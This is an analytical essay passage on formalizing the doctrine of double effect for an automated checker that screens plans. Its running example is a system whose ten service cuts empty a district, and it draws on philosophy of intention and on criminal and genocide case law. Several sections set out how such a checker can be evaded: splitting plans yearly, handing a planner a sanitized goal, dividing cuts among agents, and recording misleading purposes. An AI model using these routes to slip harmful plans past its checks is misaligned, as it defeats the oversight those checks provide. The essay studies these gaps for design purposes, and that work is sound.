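Here $\boxplus$ can mean that the agent knows something, and $I\overline{\phi}$ means that the agent's decision problem includes settling whether $\phi$ is true. If a system's decision problem is only how to save 10 units, the decline is not part of an answer, so the system doesn't intend it. The system does intend the decline if its problem is how to halve the population.

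The logic also helps with the gradual version, where DCEC seemed to need a rule for splitting intentions. In this logic, agglomeration works in both directions, so an intention that all ten losses happen implies an intention that each one happens. An intention that the population should halve is harder to split. Khaitovich and Özgün describe a clerk who intends to hand over the ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that the train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but intends neither the platform nor the time, because the only question was which ticket to take from the pile. Similarly, a system could intend the halving without intending that any particular group leave, until it works out how to bring the halving about.

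Even under the restricted principle, a regretted side effect can count as intended. By their definition, a decision problem that includes $\phi$ also includes its opposite. Suppose a conscientious system considers how to save money and whether the savings are worth a decline, and reluctantly concludes that they are. The decline is now part of its decision problem, so it intends the decline, while a system that never considered the residents doesn't. A bystander who weighed the workman's life before throwing the switch would likewise intend his death. The taxpayer avoids this result because she has no control over the monarch, but the conscientious system can control the decline, since it could stop after five cuts.

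### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) concerns a man who does himself great harm in negligible steps. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In the version in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), he gets \$10,000 for each increase and can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At every setting he has reason to go one higher. But as White (2017) points out, he also seems to have good reason to prefer setting 0, with no pain and no money, to setting 1,000, with great wealth and terrible pain that never ends.

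The self-torturer intends each increase and may know that a thousand of them lead to agony. But he doesn't intend the agony, and he would be glad if the device broke and the payments continued. He is like a system whose only goal is the savings. A penitent who turns the same dial because he wants to suffer makes every turn for the sake of the pain, although no single turn makes it noticeably worse. So an act can have a harmful purpose even when its contribution to the harm is too small to notice.

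If the self-torturer doesn't intend his own agony, what does he do wrong? According to White, the most common answer is that he should adopt a reasonable plan for when to stop and keep to it. White thinks this answer is incomplete without an explanation of what makes a plan reasonable and why the self-torturer shouldn't revise it as he goes along.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, look instead at the kind of end the self-torturer has. Some projects have no definite moment of completion. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good is good enough and how long is too long. They argue that the puzzle is solved once the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends covers such projects. A life without severe pain is plausibly an end of this kind, since no single increase in pain destroys it but a thousand do. The council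 may have a similar end, such as keeping the district a decent place to live, which no single closure defeats.

Others doubt that vagueness explains the self-torturer's case. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that an interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, contends that their argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer too. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each increase may satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping would, but denies that he should therefore always continue.

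According to all of them, the man's fault lies in how he pursues his ends over time, and none requires that he secretly wants the pain. Similarly, a system that makes ten cuts for the savings, and does more damage than the savings are worth, has failed to give the total harm its proper weight. It would be wrong to describe this failure as intending the decline.

### Choosing a package of effects

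The conscientious system's difficulty is a case of a puzzle that Bratman raised about choosing a whole package of effects. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, states it as three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational agent can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- A rational agent who considers an important side effect and acts anyway has decided to bring it about.
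- A rational agent intends whatever it decides to do.

Bratman had a good reason for holding that decisions cover the whole package. Otherwise an agent could notice each harm, set it aside and never consider the total, a strategy he called "Divide and Ignore". A checker that rounds the harm of each cut to zero leaves out the total harm in the same way.

He therefore gave up the third claim. An agent chooses the whole package, but its standing policies can keep it from intending some of the effects. Someone with a policy against harming innocent people can choose a course of action that harms them without intending the harm.

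Rozeboom objects that an agent without such a policy would have no reason to leave anything out of its intentions, so it would intend the entire package. For the district, this would mean that a system with a rule against driving residents away could make the ten cuts without intending the decline, while a system with the same interest in savings but no such rule would intend it. Peet adds that people can make exceptions to their policies, and that an agent who knowingly acts against its own policy doesn't become consistent by leaving the conflicting part out of its intentions.

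In Rozeboom's own account, an agent gives an action an end before deciding whether to do it. Suppose a woman considers asking for the Fourth of July off to see her son march in a parade. She already has a qualified intention, which is to ask in order to see the parade, provided that she decides to ask. Once she decides, she intends without qualification to ask in order to see the parade. Her decision also covers the drawbacks she has accepted, but her intention doesn't expand to include them. If it did, she would have to keep track of the means to every side effect.

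Peet doubts that leaving out side effects saves much mental effort, and does not want to give up the idea that deliberation ends in an intention. The argument about effort is even weaker for software, which could track many side effects with little computation.

Peet solves this by treating an intention as a choice of one thing *rather than* another. In his example, a billionaire pays Ben \$3 million to pump poisonous gas into a house, and Ben keeps pumping after he discovers a family inside. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he wouldn't try to stop them if they ran out of the house. All three claims can then be nearly true, as long as the decision and the intention are contrasted with the same alternative.

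A system that aims only at the savings intends the decline rather than a smaller saving, but not rather than the same saving with a stable population. To apply double effect, the checker would need to test the second contrast, because almost any agent that accepts a side effect intends it rather than giving up its goal.

### Writing the purpose into the act

Rozeboom's intentions have the form "do this in order to achieve that". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives this form to moral permission as well. In Olson's logic, $For(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ means that an agent does $\phi_1$ for the purpose $\phi_2$. Permission applies only to the pair:

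$$Perm\big(For(\phi_1,\phi_2)\big)$$

The logic has no formula for whether cutting someone with a knife is permissible in itself. It treats cutting a willing patient to save her life and cutting a rival candidate to get a job as separate cases. Two rules connect the pair of act and aim to the rest of the logic. $For(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ implies that the agent does $\phi_1$ and wills $\phi_2$ (rule R5), and that $\phi_1$ causes $\phi_2$ (rule R6).

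Olson uses the pair for a version of Kant's test of universal law. An action fails the test if it would no longer serve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone who needed money made them.

The test gives odd results for the district. Suppose the closures work because residents leave for places with better services. If every system that wanted fewer residents closed its services, nobody would have anywhere better to go, so the programme fails the test. But if the closures work because residents die early for lack of a clinic, they would work just as well if every system made them. There is then no contradiction, unless the system needs those residents for its own survival.

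Double effect can use the pairing without the Kantian test, but two of Olson's rules have to change. Under rule R3, an agent that wills something also wills everything that follows logically from it. Olson's proofs apply this rule to ordinary background facts, so an agent that wills anything also wills every fact that the axioms prove, including foreseen harms.

Rule R6 is too strict for plans with several steps. One closure doesn't cause the decline by itself, so under this rule no rational system could close one library for the sake of the decline. In Olson's notation, a single formula can cover all ten closures, just as one covers never helping anyone in another of the paper's examples. But no rule lets us infer that each closure has the same purpose as the ten together.

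A clause for double effect could work as follows. Let $For(a,t,\alpha,\phi)$ mean that agent $a$ does $\alpha$ at time $t$ in order that $\phi$, and give it three rules:

1. The agent intends $\phi$.
2. The agent believes that $\alpha$ belongs to a group of past or planned actions that is enough, together with the events it expects, to bring about $\phi$, but wouldn't be enough without $\alpha$.
3. If the agent does $\alpha$ in order that $\psi$, and wants $\psi$ as a means to $\phi$, it also does $\alpha$ in order that $\phi$.

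No rule extends purposes to known consequences. The new clause, F3c, requires that for every fluent $f$ and every moment $y$ after $t$ and up to the horizon, if $\mu(f,y)<0$, then

$$\Gamma\not\vdash For\big(a,t,\alpha,Holds(f,y)\big)$$

A parallel formula would cover good things that the agent acts in order to end. Unlike F3b, the clause doesn't require the action to start $f$. It is also narrower than the ban on every intended harm. The table gives the verdicts of these conditions alone for the delayed version, where the winter starts the decline:

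| Action | F3b | Ban on every intended harm | F3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut made for the savings, by a system that only foresees the decline | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A cut made for the decline | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| An ambulance sent by a system that intends the decline | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A burnt-out clinic closed for safety by a system that intends the decline | Passes | Fails | Passes |

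Wanting and expecting an effect don't make it the purpose of an action. The last row therefore isn't necessarily too generous, even though the closure helps to cause a decline that the system wants. Similarly, the woman in Rozeboom's example may ask only because of the parade, even if she also hopes that her request will distract her supervisor from a colleague's poor work.

F3c is an act-level check because it tests one action at one time, but it uses information about more than that action. To establish in year 1 that the library closure serves the decline, the axioms have to include the later cuts and the winter. A planner's goal doesn't settle which action serves which part of the goal. Removing one cut at a time won't show this either, because nine cuts would work as well as ten. The program would again have to examine groups of cuts.

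The verdict also depends on an honest description of the act. Olson admits that someone could accurately but uselessly describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells. Similarly, a system could record every cut as made "for the savings" and never mention the decline.

Even a perfect record of purposes would not solve the problem of proportion. In the delayed version, a system whose only goal is the savings passes F3c on every cut, however bad the decline is, and F2's sum still omits the decline.

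## Where a plan begins and ends

A plan-level check can count the decline against a system whose only goal is the savings, but only if the checker receives the ten cuts as one plan. That depends on the programmer, who chooses the starting state and the goal.

### A new plan every January

Suppose the system makes a new plan each January with the goal "balance this year's budget". Each year has a new deficit of 1 unit, which one closure covers, so the checker receives ten plans with one step each. None of the goals involves the population, so none of the plans breaks the rule against harmful goals.

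Whether the plans have a positive total utility depends on which later events the programmer lists. These are the results for the delayed version, with a harm of −20 and the hard winter in year 12:

| What the checker receives | Value of the final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-year plan, with the winter | 10 − 20 = −10 | Fails |
| Ten one-year plans, without the winter | 1 in year 1, rising to 10 in year 10 | All ten pass |
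| Ten one-year plans, each with the winter | 1 to 5 in the first five years, then 6 − 20 = −14 | The sixth fails |

In the second row, the system completes the whole programme without failing a check. The setup in the third row prevents this without joining the plans. Each plan still covers one year of closures, but its horizon extends to the winter.

Even with a long horizon, ten small plans aren't equivalent to one large plan. If the harm is −4, the sixth small plan passes with 6 − 4 = 2, but only because its final state still includes the savings from the five earlier plans. If the checker subtracts the 5 that an empty plan would have achieved, the sixth plan is worth 2 − 5 = −3 and fails, although the single ten-year plan is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and passes.

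The split also changes what is responsible for the decline. In the check on the ten-year plan, it was the programme as a whole. After the split, with the winter listed, only the sixth plan violates the do-no-harm principle, because the first five leave enough services open and by the seventh year skipping a cut no longer helps.

If the yearly goal is the system's only aim, the system doesn't intend the decline. It would make the same cuts if the decline were certain anyway. But if its designer chose yearly goals because ten of them in a row would empty the district, the designer intends the decline.

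Planning in short stages isn't suspicious in itself. A doctor who adjusts a patient's pain relief every morning plans this way, and few people would want her to fix a month of doses in advance.

### A goal the planner never receives

Now suppose that the system has two programs, one that sets targets for the district and a planner that works out how to meet them. The first program's goal is to halve the population, because small districts are cheap to run, but it gives the planner only the target of saving 10 units by closing services. The planner's goal includes only the savings, so its plan, with a harm of −4, passes.

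The target-setting program intends the decline, but the planner doesn't. If the decline were certain anyway, the target-setting program would withdraw the order, while the planner would carry out whatever order it had. The checker is right about the planner but wrong about the system as a whole. To find the intended harm, it would have to trace the planner's goal back through the aims it serves until it reached one that serves no further aim.

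An English criminal case from 1840, R v Michael, has the same structure. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse put the bottle aside, but the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although neither the nurse nor the child intended a death and the last step didn't happen as the mother had planned.

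There may also be no such aim. An official might choose "save 10 units" because savings are easy to measure, without thinking about the residents. Then nobody intends the decline, and a checker can reject the plan only for doing harm out of proportion to the savings.

### Ten agents with one cut each

The council could also give each service to a different agent and ask each agent to save 1 unit. For each agent, the other nine cuts are exogenous events. If one agent skips its cut, the other nine services still close and the district still declines. All ten agents therefore satisfy the do-no-harm principle, although their joint plan violates it.

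The rule against using harm as a means also permits most of the plans, even if the agents rely on the decline to balance the budget later. In the threshold version, the sixth cut starts the decline, so the plan of the agent making that cut fails and the other nine pass. In the delayed version, the winter starts the decline, so all ten pass.

With a harm of −20, all ten plans fail the test of total utility because the final state includes what everyone else has done. But an eleventh agent that only mended a street lamp would fail for the same reason. If the checker subtracts the result of an empty plan, all eleven plans pass.

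Whether anyone intends the decline depends on how the ten agents came to act. If a coordinator divided up the work in order to shrink the district, the coordinator intends the decline and the agents may not. If the agents agreed to shrink it, each intends the decline, even though each contributes only one closure. Their plans fail because a harm is among their goals. But if ten departments each needed to save 1 unit and never consulted one another, nobody intends the decline.

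### A change of plan halfway

Suppose the system makes five cuts for the savings and then calculates that a smaller population would be cheaper. From year 6 it intends the decline and makes the other five cuts to bring it about, but this doesn't make the first five cuts intentional steps towards it. A checker that reruns the test in year 6 finds a harmful goal and rejects the rest of the plan. Of the 32 ways of keeping or skipping the five remaining cuts, only skipping all of them prevents the decline.

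A system can also start with a harmful aim and later drop it. Suppose it closes six services in order to shrink the district, then drops that aim and closes four more for the savings. When the winter comes in year 12, nobody still intends the decline. But the system made the first six cuts to bring the decline about, and those six are enough to do so. In the same way, a man who posts a poisoned cake and regrets it the next day is still a murderer if it kills someone.

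A planning task has only one goal for the whole sequence, so it misdescribes this history. If the task uses the original goal, the checker classifies all ten cuts as impermissible because they were made to bring about the decline, and if it uses the later goal, the checker treats all ten as made for the savings. It would be more accurate to start a new plan when the aim changed.

That creates another problem if closed services can reopen. After the sixth cut, the reformed system could still prevent the decline by reopening one service before the winter. The do-no-harm principle always permits an empty plan, so a checker that starts afresh in year 7 allows the system to do nothing while the harm it set up occurs.

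### One series of acts

Criminal courts need to group acts because a murder conviction normally requires the intention and the fatal act to coincide. In Thabo Meli v R (1954), the Privy Council heard an appeal from Basutoland, now Lesotho. A group of men had planned to kill a man and make his death look like an accident. They gave him beer in a hut and struck him on the head. Thinking he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff. He was still alive, and died of exposure at the bottom.

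The victim survived the blow and died because the men left him outdoors. The defence argued that they had intended to kill him only with the blow. Lord Reid thought it "impossible to divide up what was really one series of acts in this way". The men had acted on one plan throughout, and their mistake about when he died made no difference.

The district could produce a similar mismatch. Suppose the decline takes eight closures, but the system believes that six are enough. It closes six services to shrink the district, then closes four more only to sell the buildings, as it had planned from the start. The eighth closure, made for the sale, causes the decline. F3c, the clause on what each act is for, would reject the first six closures and allow the eighth, while Lord Reid's reasoning would group all ten closures together.

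The case is more useful for assigning responsibility afterwards than for deciding what to permit. The court had to connect an intention with a death that had already happened, while a checker only has to refuse a plan. The checker could refuse this one in year 1 because of the plan's goal, whichever closure later turned out to matter.

Lord Reid also relied on a plan the men had already made. The Court of Criminal Appeal went further in R v Church (1965). A man fought with a woman, wrongly believed he had killed her and threw her into a river, where she drowned. He had no plan when the fight began, but the court said a jury could still have treated his behaviour as one series of acts. Jurors can judge that from the story as a whole, but a programmer would have to define what makes acts a series without referring to a plan.

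### A course of doses

R v Adams (1957) is closer to the case of the doctor who adjusts the medicine every morning. John Bodkin Adams, a doctor in Eastbourne, stood trial for murdering Edith Morell, an elderly patient who had received morphine and heroin over many months. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that shortening a life by weeks is as much murder as shortening it by years. But he added that a doctor may do what is proper and necessary to relieve pain, "even if the measures he takes may incidentally shorten life". The jury acquitted Adams.

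The direction supports judging a course of treatment by its medical purpose, without identifying which injection shortened the patient's life. It is weaker evidence that courts accept double effect, because Devlin relied partly on the argument that, as a matter of common sense, the illness caused the death. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, and the nurses' notebooks showed that Morell had received much less of the drugs than the prosecution claimed. Lawyers know the direction mainly from a short note in the *Criminal Law Review* and Devlin's book about the trial.

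English law has also become harder to reconcile with the doctrine. Under R v Woollin (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he knew was virtually certain to result from his actions. By that standard, a system that predicted with virtual certainty that its ten cuts would halve the population could count as intending the decline, even if its only goal was the savings.

The words "proper and necessary" would also be hard for a program to apply. In medicine, other doctors can testify about normal doses for a dying patient. The district system has no comparable profession to say how many closures are normal, so somebody has to write a standard of proportion.

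### Intent inferred from a pattern

The Genocide Convention lists five acts that count as genocide when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The Hindustan Times explains in *From a word coined in 1944 to ICJ's Rohingya ruling* that this intent is required in addition to the intent to commit the act itself. One of the five acts covers slow harm: deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction. In Akayesu (1998), the criminal tribunal for Rwanda gave examples of such conditions, including reducing essential medical services below the minimum.

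The district case isn't genocide, because the residents of a district aren't as such a protected group and families who move to the next town haven't suffered physical destruction. But judges in genocide cases who have no written plan must also infer an aim from a long series of acts. In Croatia v. Serbia (2015), the International Court of Justice required genocidal intent to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the acts in question".

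The Court applied this test again in its judgment of 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. By nine votes to six, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya during military operations in 2017. This was the first time the Court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. The law firm Akin explains in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) that the Court kept the test but didn't require a rigid or uniform pattern. The judges considered many kinds of evidence together, including hate speech, sexual violence, attacks on children and the resettlement of Rohingya land.

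Myanmar offered other explanations, such as fighting an insurgency or driving people out. The Court answered that having another aim, such as a military one, doesn't rule out genocidal intent. The dissenting judges thought the majority hadn't ruled out the other explanations and had weakened the standard of proof by accumulating background evidence.

Whether piling up evidence helps depends on how varied it is. Several facts can each have an innocent explanation while no single innocent explanation fits all of them. Ten identical cuts don't have this effect. If each cut $c_k$ is equally likely whether the system wants the decline or the savings, then, treating the cuts as separate pieces of evidence,

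$$\prod_{k=1}^{10}\frac{P(c_k\mid\text{wants the decline})}{P(c_k\mid\text{wants the savings})}=1^{10}=1$$

The tenth cut gives no more reason than the first to suspect that the decline was intended. The district system would pass the Court's test on the record of cuts alone, whatever its goal was.

Different evidence could change that. Regan's CNN report, *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*, quotes the Court's finding that the atrocities "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". If the district's deficit were only 5 units and the system still closed ten services, the need for savings would no longer explain the last five closures. If the system refused free money that would keep the clinic open, that would be further evidence.

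The Court found that Myanmar had killed members of the group, caused serious harm and imposed measures to prevent births. But according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), The Gambia did not establish its separate claim about conditions of life. The judgment therefore supports inferring an aim from varied conduct, but the Court did not find genocide in a gradual withdrawal of services.

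In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Marko Milanovic notes that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war permit it. This supports the view that acceptable steps can form part of an unacceptable whole, since an act that those laws permit can still be part of a genocidal campaign.

The standard of proof fits a program less well. The Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence because it is holding a state responsible for one of the gravest wrongs in international law. A council deciding whether to authorise ten closures could reasonably refuse on much weaker evidence. Unlike a court, it can also rerun the same system in a simulation where the population stays stable.

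States have a separate duty to prevent genocide once they know, or should know, of a serious risk. In 2007, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but not for committing it. A council that watches ten agents empty a district could similarly fail to prevent the decline, even if neither the council nor any of the agents intended it.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

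A programmer could group all acts that serve the same goal, as Lord Reid did, but the result would depend on how broadly someone describes the goal. This rule gets the January planner wrong because balancing the budget for year 1 and balancing it for year 2 are different goals, so the ten cuts never become one plan. Describing the goal as "balancing budgets" would join the cuts, but describing it as "serving the council" would also join them to every ambulance the system sends.

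Grouping acts by the harm they jointly cause avoids this problem. It joins the ten January plans, and the cuts of ten separate agents, regardless of anyone's goals. But if the village baker retires and the loss of his shop helps push families out of the district, the rule makes his retirement part of the same plan as the system's closures. Under the rule, there is also no plan if the council stops the system after four cuts, because no harm has occurred, even if the system was trying to halve the population.

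The easiest rule to program is a fixed period. For example, the checker could treat everything the system does in ten years as one plan. But if in year 3 the system also repaired a flood barrier worth 50, the total would be 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, and the closures would pass even though the barrier would have protected the district just as well without the closures.

Fixed periods also encourage evasion. Banks in the United States must report cash deposits of more than \$10,000 and add up the deposits that one customer makes on the same day. Someone with \$27,000 could avoid a report by depositing \$9,000 on each of three days. Congress therefore made it an offence to split deposits in order to avoid a report, so the depositor's purpose matters again.

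The fourth option is to group everything that one agent does. International courts do this when they treat the acts of soldiers and officials as the conduct of the state they serve. The rule is harder to apply to software. Suppose a new version of the system takes over after year 5 and inherits the list of planned closures. With a harm of −20, the old version's five cuts have a value of 5 and pass. The new version gets all the blame for a programme that the old one designed.

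None of these rules works for every condition of double effect, but the checker can use different rules for different conditions. The conditions on intention concern what acts are for, so the checker should group acts by purpose, including the purposes of whoever set the goal or divided up the work. For the condition on proportion, which concerns the effects of acts, the checker should group all acts under the council's control that contribute to the same harm, and count only the benefits of those acts.

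With these two boundaries, the January planner has no bad intention, but its ten cuts fail on proportion if the harm is −20. The check catches the target-setting program and the coordinator because of their purposes, and it groups the ten independent departments together because of the harm they cause. The baker is outside the council's control. The flood barrier doesn't contribute to the decline, so its value can't offset the harm from the closures.

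This combination still gets some cases wrong. If two neighbouring councils each control five of the ten services, neither council's closures cause a decline by themselves, so both programmes pass. Even within one council, a failed check on ten independent departments doesn't determine which should stop. Any five closures are harmless together, so someone still has to choose which five departments may go ahead.
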